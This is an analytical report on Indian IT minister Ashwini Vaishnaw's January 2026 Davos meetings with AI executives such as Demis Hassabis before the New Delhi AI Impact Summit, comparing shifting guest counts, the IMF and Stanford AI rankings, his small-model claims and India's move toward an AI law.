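# Ashwini Vaishnaw's Davos meetings with AI companies before the 2026 New Delhi AI Impact Summit

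## The summit, the minister and the guest list from December to February

In January 2026, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, met technology executives at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland. He urged them to take part in the AI Impact Summit, an international conference on artificial intelligence (AI) that India was about to host in New Delhi. One of the executives was Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. The Indian news agency ANI reported on 23 January that after the meeting Hassabis had confirmed that he would attend (*Look forward to continuing our conversation at Summit*, 2026), although an Indian official had already named him as a confirmed guest on 29 December 2025.

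Vaishnaw also met Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. His other Davos meetings included ones with Google Cloud and Meta, according to Free Press Journal's *India Showcases 3 Key Objectives Of Upcoming 'AI Impact Summit' At Davos*. He said he met Hassabis and Lehane to encourage "active participation" in the summit. How much encouragement was still needed depends on who had already agreed to attend, and the main evidence for that is a series of official counts and press lists from late December to mid-February.

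### The minister, his ministry and Davos

Vaishnaw holds three cabinet posts: railways, information and broadcasting, and electronics and information technology. He took over the railway and technology portfolios in July 2021. He has sat in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, since June 2019, according to STPI's official profile, *Shri Ashwini Vaishnaw*. He has degrees from the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur and the Wharton business school in Pennsylvania. Before politics, he spent about 15 years as a civil servant, becoming known for his work on public-private partnerships in infrastructure, and then held senior posts at General Electric and Siemens, according to the government, as cited in NDTV's *IIT, Wharton Alum Ashwini Vaishnaw Is Minister For Railways, Technology*. He was still IT minister in mid-November 2026, when he called for India to make its own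 chipmaking machinery, according to IANS's *India must build indigenous semiconductor manufacturing equipment ecosystem* (2026).

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, or MeitY, makes policy on information technology, electronics and the internet. It is also responsible for online public services, the growth of the electronics and software industries, and cyber security, according to India Science and Technology's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY)*, a government directory entry. MeitY organised the summit under its IndiaAI Mission, a programme that supports computing power, datasets, home-grown AI models and start-ups. S. Krishnan, the IT secretary and the ministry's most senior civil servant, gave the first guest numbers. Executives who met Vaishnaw were therefore talking to both the summit's host and the minister responsible for much of the policy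 governing technology companies in India.

"Davos" usually means the World Economic Forum's annual January meeting in the ski resort of that name. *Davos 2026* (Markovitz, 2025) gives the 2026 meeting's dates as 19 to 23 January and its theme as "A Spirit of Dialogue". The World Economic Forum (2026) expected close to 3,000 leaders from more than 130 countries, including close to 65 heads of state and government and nearly 850 chief executives and chairs. According to McKinsey's *What is Davos?*, attendance is by invitation only, and the meeting is famous for networking in corridors, hotel suites and restaurants.

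Many of the people Vaishnaw wanted at the summit were in Davos for the week, so he could meet them without traveling to their headquarters. Davos closed only 24 days before the New Delhi summit opened, which left enough time to persuade someone who was hesitating or to settle who would speak. It was too late to start recruiting from nothing, but India had begun well before.

### The fourth summit in the series

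Britain hosted the first of these summits, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023. South Korea followed with the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 and France with the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, counted New Delhi as the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South, a loose term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. (Indian accounts sometimes add a meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, which the usual count leaves out.)

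The summit took place at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre in New Delhi, from 16 to 20 February 2026, and the organisers later kept its exhibition open for an extra day. Press reports from December give 15 February as the start, probably because the organisers had planned a public innovation festival for that date. *India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a background paper published by the government's Press Information Bureau on 21 January, includes a provisional timetable. Panels and the exhibition were to run all week, with a research symposium and a dinner on 18 February and a council meeting of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, on 20 February. India most needed famous guests on 19 February, when the opening ceremony, the plenary for national leaders and the roundtable for chief executives were all scheduled.

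The aims had moved since Bletchley Park, and Indian officials were open about it. Krishnan told reporters in December that the first summit "was primarily about AI safety" while this one was "looking at impact". He wanted the assembled governments to agree on a declaration that would support inclusion and what he called the democratisation of AI resources, meaning wider access to the computing power, data and models that a few countries and companies now hold. The organisers arranged the agenda under three "sutras", a Sanskrit word for guiding principles: People, Planet and Progress. Below these came seven working groups, or "chakras":

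- human capital
- inclusion for social empowerment
- safe and trusted AI
- science
- resilience, innovation and efficiency
- democratising AI resources
- AI for economic growth and social good

The first summit was entirely about safety, which was now the subject of one of seven working groups. Vaishnaw gave it more prominence at Davos, where he presented safety frameworks as one of three goals, alongside economic impact and access for the Global South. In late January, Krishnan also spoke of a shared global understanding of safe and responsible deployment, according to IANS's *Upcoming ‘India AI Impact Summit’ receives massive global response*. The emphasis on deployment fit India's main interest, which was using AI in farming, health care and government.

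India used several technical terms in its talks with the companies. An AI model is a trained program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size. According to The Manufacturing Frontier's *India in first bouquet of AI Nations, focused on diffusion and ROI*, Vaishnaw said at Davos that models with 20 to 50 billion parameters could handle nearly 95 per cent of uses. Developers train and run most large models on chips called graphics processing units, or GPUs. A sovereign model is one that a country builds and controls at home, so that foreign suppliers cannot withdraw it.

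India was pursuing sovereign models while courting foreign companies whose chips and models it did not want to depend on entirely. The guest list included the heads of such companies. In early February officials reported in the Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) that more than 38,000 GPUs were available through a government portal. Users paid a subsidised rate of under 100 rupees an hour, compared with more than 200 rupees elsewhere. The government was also building a separate, secure cluster of 3,000 newer GPUs for sovereign and strategic work.

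### The December list

Krishnan briefed reporters on 29 December. The news agency PTI quoted him directly, in copy that ran as The Week's *PM to inaugurate expo opening ceremony of India AI Impact Summit*. "We have confirmations from", he said, and gave seven names:

- Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, now a philanthropist
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models
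- Shantanu Narayen of Adobe, a software company
- Marc Benioff of Salesforce, which sells business software
- Cristiano Amon of the chip designer Qualcomm
- Raj Subramaniam of the delivery company FedEx

He said about 50 chief executives and founders from around the world had confirmed and he expected the list to grow substantially after the holidays.

PTI was less certain about three other executives. Citing unnamed sources rather than Krishnan, it said that Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the dominant maker of GPUs; Sam Altman of OpenAI; and Lip-Bu Tan of Intel were "widely expected". Because all ten names appeared in one article, readers could easily have taken them for a single list.

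Even the seven firm names were confirmed only by the host. PTI quoted none of the guests, and an organiser has good reason to announce an acceptance early. But Krishnan named individuals on the record, which is good evidence that more than three weeks before Hassabis and Vaishnaw met in Davos, the ministry believed Hassabis was coming to the summit. In January, Outlook Business' *Who's joining India AI Impact Summit in Delhi next month* repeated the list with Hassabis among the confirmed. Of the seven, only Hassabis and Amodei ran leading AI laboratories. The ministry had not yet announced anyone from OpenAI, Meta or Nvidia as confirmed, so judging by the public record, Vaishnaw had more to gain from meeting OpenAI or Meta than from meeting Hassabis.

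New India Abroad's *Indian PM Modi to inaugurate India AI Impact Summit*, a second account of the briefing, gives more figures. Krishnan said more than 50 chief executives and founders and over 100 senior academics had confirmed. He also said over 100 "AI leaders, including CEOs, CXOs, and chief scientists" were likely to attend the main sessions. CXO is business shorthand for any executive with "chief" in the job title.

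### The January count and the February lists

MeitY held a press conference on 30 January, a week after Davos ended. Vaishnaw chaired it, and the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, and the government's principal scientific adviser, Ajay Sood, attended, according to NeGD's official notice, *India AI Impact Summit Receives Phenomenal Global Response*. Vaishnaw predicted that the summit would be the biggest AI summit yet. He said that nearly $70 billion of investment was already flowing into AI infrastructure in India and could double by the end of the summit, and he promised a larger second edition of the IndiaAI Mission in five or six months. The confirmed participants were now 15 heads of state or government, over 40 ministers, more than 100 academics and "100-plus leading CEOs and CXOs", according to a PTI report published by Daily Excelsior as *Vaishnaw promises ‘larger scale’ second-version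 of India AI Mission up ahead*.

News outlets described the last of those figures differently. The state broadcaster, in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 to be held at Bharat Mandapam* (2026), reported over 100 "global leaders, including CEOs", which could include almost anyone important. A day later ANI reported that "more than 100 global CEOs" were expected, in Lokmat Times' *India AI Impact Summit is receiving phenomenal response*. The number stayed at 100 in each report, but ANI left out the finance and technology chiefs whom PTI had included and described the whole group as CEOs.

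More names followed in early February, when Free Press Journal's *Sundar Pichai, Sam Altman, Bill Gates* listed Gates, Altman, Amodei, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, David Zapolsky of Amazon and Meta's chief AI officer Alexandr Wang. On 10 February, Business Today's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) listed most of them, along with Hassabis, Huang, Microsoft's president Brad Smith, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral AI. It also listed several Indian executives, including the Infosys co-founder Nandan Nilekani. It named Arundhati Bhattacharya, the head of Salesforce's Indian business, but not Benioff. His absence proves little, because the outlet presented its list as a selection.

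Altman, Pichai, Wang and Smith were not among the seven confirmations in December. Vaishnaw met people from OpenAI, Google Cloud and Meta at Davos in between, which may have helped secure acceptances, but the timing fits other explanations equally well. In December, PTI's sources already expected Altman to attend, and before Davos Krishnan had predicted a rush of acceptances in the new year.

The lists were also provisional. Business Today wrote only that the guests it listed were "expected to attend", and the government's paper of 21 January had called its list of notable attendees tentative. ETV Bharat's *India AI Summit 2026* still named Huang and Gates two days before the opening, but neither attended.

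### Why the counts do not line up

Officials and reporters counted different groups of people, and they mixed forecasts with confirmations. The figures for the main groups were as follows.

| Date | Source | Heads of state or government | Ministers | Executives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 December | The Week | 15–20 expected | more than 50 countries expected at ministerial level | about 50 chief executives and founders confirmed |
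| 29 December | New India Abroad | no figure | no figure | more than 50 chief executives and founders confirmed; over 100 "AI leaders" likely |
| 30 January | Daily Excelsior | 15 confirmed | over 40 confirmed | more than 100 chief executives and other senior executives confirmed |
| 8 February | Press Information Bureau | 15–20 expected | over 50 expected | more than 40 chief executives expected |
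| Eve of the opening ceremony | Prime Minister's Office | more than 20 expected | around 60 expected, including vice ministers | around 100 chief executives and founders expected |

Much of the apparent doubling in the number of chief executives between December and January, the month of the Davos meetings, seems to have come from a wider definition and from likely guests becoming confirmed ones. Krishnan's 50 in December were chief executives and founders, while the 100-plus of 30 January also included other senior executives. The January figure is more comparable to his other December number, the 100 or more "AI leaders" he already thought likely to come, though that group also included chief scientists.

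The press office's figure of 8 February is further reason to doubt that more than 100 chief executives had confirmed by the end of January. Nine days later, officials were expecting only "more than 40 global and Indian CEOs", though they may have been reusing an old number. The fall in the figure for ministers, from over 50 in December to over 40 in January, only reflects the change from a forecast to a count of confirmations. A foreign ministry official said at the closing briefing that 20 world leaders and 45 ministerial-level delegations had attended, according to Digital Watch's *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026*.

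The best like-for-like comparison is between December's figure of about 50 chief executives and founders and the 100 or so whom the Prime Minister's Office expected on the eve of the opening ceremony. The office listed 150 academics and researchers separately, along with 400 technology chiefs, vice-presidents and philanthropists. The top tier of business guests may therefore have doubled, but over seven weeks rather than in January alone. Krishnan's 50 were also "global" figures, while the later count may have included Indian founders. None of the totals came with a full list of names, so they do not show how many of the additional guests had met Vaishnaw in Davos.

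## The case Vaishnaw made for India in public at Davos

At Davos, Vaishnaw argued on stage and on camera that India was already one of the world's leading AI countries. This mattered for attendance at the New Delhi summit, because executives deciding whether to go would want to know whether India was a serious maker of AI or mainly a large market for it.

### Three objectives and five layers

He gave the summit three objectives: impact, accessibility and safety. According to an agency report in Free Press Journal's *World Economic Forum 2026 Davos* (2026), impact meant using AI to raise efficiency and productivity across the economy. Accessibility meant bringing AI within reach of India and the Global South. He cited UPI, India's instant payment system, and said other countries were watching to see whether India could build something as cheap and scalable for AI. Safety meant guardrails and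 guidelines, and he wanted India to build the tools for these at home. Little in this would put off foreign companies, which stood to gain customers from the first two objectives.

Vaishnaw based his case for India on what he called the five layers of AI. Applications are the programs people use, such as a tool that helps a doctor read a scan. They run on models, which run on chips. The chips sit in data centres and networks, which make up the infrastructure layer and need energy, the fifth layer. Vaishnaw said India was working on all five and "making very good progress".

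Vaishnaw cared most about applications. In edited remarks published as *Ashwini Vaishnaw, Union Minister of Electronics and Information Technology*, he said the return on investment would come from the application layer. At Davos he predicted that India would probably become the world's biggest supplier of AI services. He said Indian firms would go into a company, learn how the business worked and then use AI to build what it needed. India's large IT services industry already does much the same with ordinary software. The government calls its wider plan to spread AI into everyday use an "AI diffusion" strategy. The Press Information Bureau gives farming advice, early diagnosis and public services as examples.

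A count of active layers favors India, because a country can work in all five and still be far behind in several. Vaishnaw's own timetable for the most advanced chips, for instance, ran to 2032.

### Who put India in the second group

The best-known exchange of Vaishnaw's week took place on 20 January, in a 45-minute panel called "AI Power Play, No Referees". Ian Bremmer, president of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, moderated. Vaishnaw appeared alongside Kristalina Georgieva, managing director of the International Monetary Fund (IMF); Brad Smith of Microsoft; and Khalid Al-Falih, Saudi Arabia's investment minister. Digital Watch's *AI Power Play, No Referees* (2026) has the full transcript, which differs from much of the press coverage.

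Georgieva spoke first. She said the IMF had built an index of how ready countries were for AI, and sorted countries into "those who make it happen, those who watch it happen" and those who wonder what is happening. She named the United States, Denmark and Singapore as the top three. China had potent capabilities, she said, but its size kept it from ranking that high. She mentioned Saudi Arabia and India as emerging economies "in the higher spectrum", and credited India's bet on information technology. She did not assign India to any of her three categories.

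Bremmer restated her categories, put the United States and China in the top one, and later introduced India as "an AI player, but clearly in the second grouping that Kristalina's talking about". He asked how far India could chart its own course between the two powers. Before answering, Vaishnaw rejected that grouping. "Actually, clearly in the first group", he said, and went through the five layers. He ended by citing Stanford University rankings and said he did not know what criteria the IMF had used.

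Georgieva corrected Bremmer before the session ended. When Al-Falih said Saudi Arabia was among the countries that make AI happen, she replied that she had "not declared either India or Saudi Arabia in the second category" and would accept the claim. Vaishnaw thanked her. Bremmer joked that everyone was now in the first category and there would be participation prizes, and Georgieva said she would not go that far.

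Many reports nevertheless attributed the label to Georgieva. Lokmat Times ran the news agency ANI's story as *At Davos, Ashwini Vaishnaw pushes back* (2026), with a headline saying the IMF chief had called India a "Second-Tier AI Power". Business Standard's *India is in top tier of AI economies, not second rung* (2026) also attributed the label to her, and dated the panel to Wednesday, a day late. A dispute with the IMF is more newsworthy than one with a moderator, and Vaishnaw's wording may also have contributed to the mistake. He spoke of the IMF's criteria and then of "your classification", so anyone who saw only a clip of his answer could reasonably have thought he was addressing Georgieva.

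Georgieva repeated her correction in an interview with the broadcaster NDTV, reported in *It Was The Moderator*. She said "the moderator was speculating", and called the affair a "small hiccup" and India "one of the major forces in developing AI". (NDTV dates the interview to Tuesday but also to the day after the panel, which makes Wednesday 21 January more likely.) Another NDTV report (2026) correctly attributed the remark to Bremmer. The World Economic Forum's live blog, *Live from Davos 2026* (Markovitz, Letzing and colleagues, 2026), omitted the exchange but included Vaishnaw's point about return on investment.

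The episode did no visible damage to relations. Georgieva came to the February summit and called India's AI work "phenomenal" because it aimed to democratise the technology, according to Business Today's *India has shown AI need not increase the divide* (2026).

### What the IMF and Stanford measured

Georgieva's praise was warmer than India's rank in the IMF's own AI Preparedness Index suggests. The index, published in June 2024, ranked India 72nd of 174 economies, according to *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India*, an article on IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI portal. That rank is slightly above the midpoint.

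The Stanford ranking that Vaishnaw preferred comes from the university's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, an online dashboard that compares the strength and activity of countries' AI industries and research. It combines 42 indicators in eight areas, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*. India rose from seventh the year before to third in the 2025 edition, which used 2024 data.

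| Country | IMF score (out of 1) | IMF rank | Stanford score | Stanford rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.77 | top three | 78.60 | 1 |
| China | 0.63 | 31 | 36.95 | 2 |
| India | 0.49 | 72 | 21.59 | 3 |

The ranks are so far apart because the IMF and Stanford measured different things. The IMF assessed how well prepared an economy is to absorb AI by adding up scores for digital infrastructure, human capital and labour market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Deccan Chronicle's *India scores lower than some Asian peers in AI preparedness* lists the component scores. India scored 0.11 for digital infrastructure against China's 0.19, a difference that accounts for more than half of the overall gap between them. India matched China on regulation and ethics, at 0.15 each. On human capital and labour policies, where Indian officials might have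 expected to do well, it scored 0.12, behind China's 0.15 and the United States' 0.18.

None of those components measures how many models or chips a country produces. Denmark can therefore rank near the top without building any of the world's leading models, while China, which builds several, can rank 31st. This makes the index a poor guide to who "makes AI happen", the question Bremmer and Vaishnaw were arguing about. Georgieva herself had obscured this by presenting her three categories and the index together.

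Stanford's tool addresses the question more directly. It covers research, talent, infrastructure, economic impact, policy, responsible AI and public opinion, and it does rank India third. But India's score was a little over a quarter of the American one and under three-fifths of China's. South Korea, in fourth place with 17.24, was much closer to India than India was to China. On these scores, the leading group would probably include only the United States and China, or even the United States alone. NDTV also noted that India still trailed both countries in investment and in the most advanced AI development.

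On stage, Vaishnaw claimed more than the ranking supports. He said Stanford placed India third for "AI penetration", "AI preparedness" and "AI talent", then corrected the talent rank to second. The third place that news outlets reported is a single overall rank for all 42 indicators, not a separate rank for penetration or preparedness. Preparedness is the IMF's concept. The second place for talent may come from another Stanford measure, but he did not name one. In February, the Press Information Bureau made the safer claim that Stanford had ranked India "among the top three AI nations".

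### The claim about small models

Vaishnaw also told Bremmer that the contest to build the largest models mattered less than people thought. "ROI [return on investment] doesn't come from creating a very large model", he said. He argued that models of 20 or 50 billion parameters could do 95 per cent of the work, and that India already had what he called a bouquet of them.

He gave no source for the 95 per cent figure, on stage or in the coverage that followed, and did not say what it measured. It could be a share of the questions people type into chatbots, of the jobs companies want to automate, or of the money to be made, and the true figure might be very different for each. A few minutes later he said that a 30-billion-parameter model was good for 80 per cent of the work. Both figures sound like rules of thumb, but they are consistent if the remaining 15 percentage points depend on models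 nearer the top of his range of 20 to 50 billion parameters.

His claim about hardware is easier to check. He said that a company could run a 50-billion-parameter model on one GPU. The main constraint is memory, since the chip has to hold all the parameters while the model runs. Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so 50 billion of them take up 100 gigabytes (GB). A widely used type of data-centre GPU has 80 GB, which is too little. Storing each parameter less precisely, a technique called quantisation, shrinks the model:

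| Bits per parameter | Memory for 50 billion parameters | Fits in 80 GB? |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100 GB | no |
| 8 | 50 GB | yes, with 30 GB to spare |
| 4 | 25 GB | yes, with 55 GB to spare |

The chip needs the spare memory to store working data for each conversation. At 8 bits the loss of quality is usually small, and at 4 bits it can become noticeable. Some newer GPUs have well over 100 GB of memory and can hold the model at 16 bits. So Vaishnaw was right that one GPU can run one copy of the model, though a service for millions of people would need many copies.

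He went further and said that a 30-billion-parameter model does not need a GPU at all. At 4 bits per parameter, such a model takes up 15 GB, which fits easily in an ordinary server's memory. But it would run more slowly there than on a GPU, because a standard model has to read all its parameters to produce each token (a word or part of one). Server memory that delivers 300 GB a second allows at most 20 tokens a second, while a GPU whose memory delivers 2,000 GB a second could manage more than 130. Twenty is tolerable for one person reading an answer, but the GPU can also serve many people at once far more efficiently.

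All of this concerns running a model, but a country that wants sovereign models also has to train them, which takes far more memory. A common training method needs about 16 bytes for each parameter and the values used to update it, or 800 GB for a 50-billion-parameter model. That would fill ten 80 GB chips before counting the data being processed, and developers use many more than ten to finish in a reasonable time.

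Vaishnaw used these numbers to make a geopolitical argument. He said that if a country with a very large model switched it off, India would still meet 95 per cent of its needs with its own models, so owning the large model would give the other country no real power. Al-Falih similarly predicted that AI would quickly become a commodity that no single company or country controlled, although he thought American companies were ahead for now.

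The argument has some force where India has a substitute, but it is uncertain how far India had one in January. Vaishnaw said the country's models were already at work in several sectors, yet the summit a month later was also due to feature the rollout of Indian models. The Press Information Bureau reported in February that officials had received more than 500 proposals for home-grown models and selected 12 start-ups in the first two rounds. The government's shared platform, AIKosh, offered 273 models by February, but it had only 26,000 downloads by the end of December, which is modest for a plan to bring AI to a whole population.

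Foreign suppliers can also withdraw services such as email and cloud storage, and India's own small models would be little help to a firm that lost those. Pranjal Sharma, an Indian columnist in the audience, recalled an Indian company that had lost its digital services within seconds. Smith agreed that countries now depend so heavily on technology that a shutdown is a real worry. He called for international agreements to rule it out and mentioned Microsoft's work with India on "assurance of supply".

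Events later in 2026 exposed another gap in his reasoning, because the share of tasks that small models can do is a poor measure of the power a stronger model gives an attacker. The July edition of *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a column on digital regulation (Nadkarni, 2026), reported that the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, had given banks until 30 June to submit board-approved assessments of how well they were protected against cyber risks from frontier AI. On 5 June its deputy governor, Swaminathan Janakiraman, confirmed that the central bank and other regulators were dealing with "Mythos-class" models. Mythos, a line of models from Anthropic, is unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. An Indian bank might do all of its own work with a 30-billion-parameter model and still need protection from an attacker with a much stronger one.

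India is pursuing large models as well as small ones. Nadkarni (2026) reports in the August edition of *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that, as of July, the government had identified 20 proposals for sovereign models, 12 for large language models and eight for small ones. The figures don't include parameter counts, so some of the "large" models may fall within Vaishnaw's range.

The evidence better supports his emphasis on use. Smith told the panel that 25 per cent of people in the global north used generative AI, compared with only 14 per cent in the global south, and that the gap was growing. He thought India was on the right track. In October, analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) considered wider adoption and managing its effects a more immediate concern for India than the dangers of ever more powerful AI, because India was not yet pushing the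 frontier of the technology. Their view supports his policy of putting adoption first, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that India was "clearly in the first group".

### "Might go bust"

In the same answer, Vaishnaw speculated that the people creating very large models "might go bust in the coming years", adding, "You never know." He named no companies, but that same week he met Hassabis and Lehane, whose companies build some of the largest models in the world.

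The remark does not fit the two companies equally well as a forecast, because Google can fund its laboratory from a very profitable advertising business, while OpenAI relied heavily on outside investors. Bremmer turned to Al-Falih and said that Vaishnaw was talking about people who had been raising a lot of money in the United States.

Vaishnaw could make this remark and still court the companies. India wanted their investment, their products and the attention they would bring to New Delhi, and he could want all of that while denying that India depended on them. A buyer who says he has a cheaper alternative can also bargain better. The remark was still an odd one for a host to make about prospective guests, but there is no sign that it kept anyone away.

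### The shared pool of 38,000 GPUs

Bremmer later asked how India was deploying AI at home, and Vaishnaw began with the shortage of GPUs. He said that big technology companies control access to them in many rich countries, whereas India had "empanelled" 38,000, meaning that it had put their suppliers on an approved list. Under this public-private partnership, students, researchers and start-ups can rent the chips at the subsidised rate. The next steps in his plan were the free models, then AI training for 10 million people and a shift of the IT industry towards AI services.

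The original target for the pool was 10,000 GPUs, Vaishnaw said in Outlook Business' *India Bets on Innovation Over Regulation in AI*. The pool had passed 34,000 by 30 May 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025), and in February 2026 officials announced an expansion to more than 58,000. At Davos, Vaishnaw said the price was about one-third of that in most countries. The official hourly rates published in February show only that it was less than half.

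The hours granted are a better guide to how much computing power users get than the number of chips on the list. By late July the government had approved 9.3 million GPU hours for 237 projects, Nadkarni reported. All 38,000 GPUs running day and night would get through that in about ten days, so the subsidised use was a small part of the total capacity, though other customers may rent the same chips outside the scheme. Projects received an average of about 39,000 hours each, with big differences between them. That average is equivalent to running 64 GPUs for about 25 days, which is useful for a university group or a young company adapting an existing model, but small for anyone training a large one from scratch.

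The pool also leaves India dependent on foreign suppliers. It widens access within the country, but the leading GPUs are American designs. Vaishnaw replied at Davos that many companies and countries were bringing out their own chips, so buyers would not have to depend on any one of them.

### From techno-legal regulation to an AI law

Near the end of the panel, Bremmer asked about regulation, and Vaishnaw set out what he calls a techno-legal approach. He said a government could not just pass a law "and believe that everything will fall in place", but also had to develop technical tools against the harms it was worried about. He gave three examples: software that reduces bias, deepfake detectors accurate enough for a court to rely on, and methods of "unlearning", which remove the influence of particular data from a model before a company deploys it.

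By July the government was paying for some of this work, supporting 13 projects on subjects such as deepfake detection, bias and privacy. The approach makes sense for deepfakes, since a ban is hard to enforce if nobody can prove that a video is fake. But detectors can't replace laws on who is liable when an AI system causes harm, or on what a developer must test before releasing a model.

In January India had no plans for a general law on AI. At a pre-summit event, Vaishnaw had said that where regulation and innovation conflicted, "we consciously tilt towards innovation", and contrasted this with Europe. The speech was also covered in Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation*. In November 2025 MeitY had issued voluntary-sounding guidelines built around seven principles. On 19 December the government told the Rajya Sabha that existing laws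 and sector regulators could handle the risks and that a single AI law was not needed at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). Foreign companies deciding whether to invest would have found this reassuring.

The position began to change within five months of Davos. In June Vaishnaw told a news agency that he saw "a requirement for a new law" because AI had changed the world so much since parliament passed the Information Technology Act in 2000, exchange4media's *AI era may need a new rulebook* reported. Krishnan, the IT secretary, said in July that "the time is getting right" for one, according to Free Press Journal's *Time to think of dedicated law to regulate AI*, but he would not predict when it might pass. On 9 July he said the ministry would start consulting interested groups and drafting the law.

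On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) described it as the foundation of India's techno-legal framework. According to an agency report in Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), he said safety would be the paper's most important subject, but he still held that legislation alone could not govern AI. He also expected the industry to take primary responsibility for dealing with the risks.

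He was firmer at a conference in New Delhi on 23 October. Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026) reports that he said the risks of AI had crossed a threshold at which India should have a law, but the deadline had become a less specific "coming weeks". He also urged the countries with the world's top three or four AI ecosystems, which include India on Stanford's ranking, to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology.

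EconoTimes observed that he did not say what had changed the government's mind. The central bank's concern about Mythos-class models is one plausible cause, and deepfakes, which he raised repeatedly, are another. The techno-legal idea remained, but he was now promising the law, the half of it that he had treated as insufficient in January.

The month he had allowed for the paper ended on 8 November. On 6 December the paper was still delayed, and the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

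## Google DeepMind: what Demis Hassabis confirmed

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and still runs it, though Google bought the company in January 2014. Its program AlphaGo was the first to beat the world champion at the board game Go, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Demis Hassabis*. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for a later system, AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins and so helps researchers understand diseases and look for drugs.

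Hassabis was one of the few people who both ran a leading AI company and had won a Nobel Prize for science, which made him valuable to a summit with its own research symposium. His visit would also be news because he had never been to India. Google had reasons to send him too. In Davos, he told the Indian business site Moneycontrol that India was Google's largest market by number of users and that the company did a significant amount of its AI research in Bengaluru, Storyboard18 reported.

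### Two posts about one meeting

Vaishnaw and Hassabis both posted on X about their meeting. In a post that covered both Hassabis and OpenAI's Chris Lehane, Vaishnaw said they had discussed India's growing role in "shaping AI for global good" and that he had "encouraged active participation in the AI Impact Summit". Hassabis, in a post addressed to Vaishnaw, said he had enjoyed talking about what AI could do for humanity and about India's part in it, and was "looking forward to continuing our conversation at the Summit!"

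Vaishnaw's wording could equally mean that he was still trying to persuade Hassabis to come or that Hassabis was already coming and Vaishnaw wanted him to give a speech or bring an announcement. Hassabis wrote as if his trip was settled. Neither man mentioned an invitation, an acceptance or a decision made at the meeting.

They did not give the day of the meeting either. Blockchain.News' *India’s Expanding Role in Global AI Development Highlighted at WEF 2026* (2026), an item on a news aggregator, dates both posts to 22 January. ANI published its story at 10:15 a.m. Indian time on 23 January, which was 5:45 a.m. in Davos. The meeting therefore almost certainly took place by 22 January, and ANI's date is only the date of its report.

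### How the post became a confirmation

ANI began its story by saying that Hassabis had "confirmed his participation" in the summit "following a meeting" with Vaishnaw. The only evidence it quoted from Hassabis was his post. "Confirmed" is a fair word, since he wrote that he looked forward to a conversation at the summit, which implies that he will attend. But the sentence also suggests that he decided to attend because of the meeting, and ANI did not mention that Krishnan had already listed him as confirmed in December.

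Outlets that republish agency copy then spread the story. Lokmat Times ran ANI's text automatically, with a notice that no editor had reviewed it, and LatestLY (2026) carried the same opening. Two others made the claim more prominent by putting "confirms" in their headlines. Asianet Newsable's staff wrote only the headline of *Davos WEF* (2026), and New Kerala ran the same text as *Google DeepMind CEO Confirms Delhi AI Summit After Davos Talks with Minister* (2026). All of these reports came from one agency story about one post, so they do not corroborate one another.

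TelecomLive's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis meets IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026) gave a more cautious account based on the same post, reporting only that the two had met and that Hassabis looked forward to continuing the conversation in New Delhi.

Tathya's *Vaishnaw On AI Push* (2026) went further than ANI and reported that Vaishnaw had "extended a formal invitation to both leaders". Vaishnaw wrote only that he had encouraged them to take part. The government's notice, Digital India's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw Highlights Global Confidence in Bharat at WEF* (2026), doesn't mention an invitation, but it is only one sentence long. Vaishnaw may have handed over a ceremonial letter, but a first invitation in late January would make no sense for a guest his ministry had announced in December. "Formal invitation" was probably Tathya's paraphrase of "encouraged".

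### Whether the meeting secured his attendance

Krishnan had confirmed Hassabis's attendance long before the meeting with Vaishnaw, so the meeting cannot have produced the first confirmation. Hassabis himself may also have confirmed it before they met. In the Moneycontrol interview, on 20 January, he said that he had never visited India and was looking forward to the summit and to meeting DeepMind's local team. If the interview came after the meeting, the meeting could have influenced what he said.

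The post was still useful to India, though probably more as publicity than as a way to secure Hassabis's attendance, since he had given no sign of wavering. Telling his own followers that he was going would have made it more awkward to pull out. The host's confirmation was no guarantee, as Bill Gates was on the same December list and did not attend.

Vaishnaw may instead have wanted Hassabis to do more at the summit. Hassabis later gave two keynote speeches and joined the prime minister's roundtable, which counts as active participation. But the organisers would probably have offered these roles to a Nobel laureate who ran Google's AI laboratory even if he had not met Vaishnaw in Davos.

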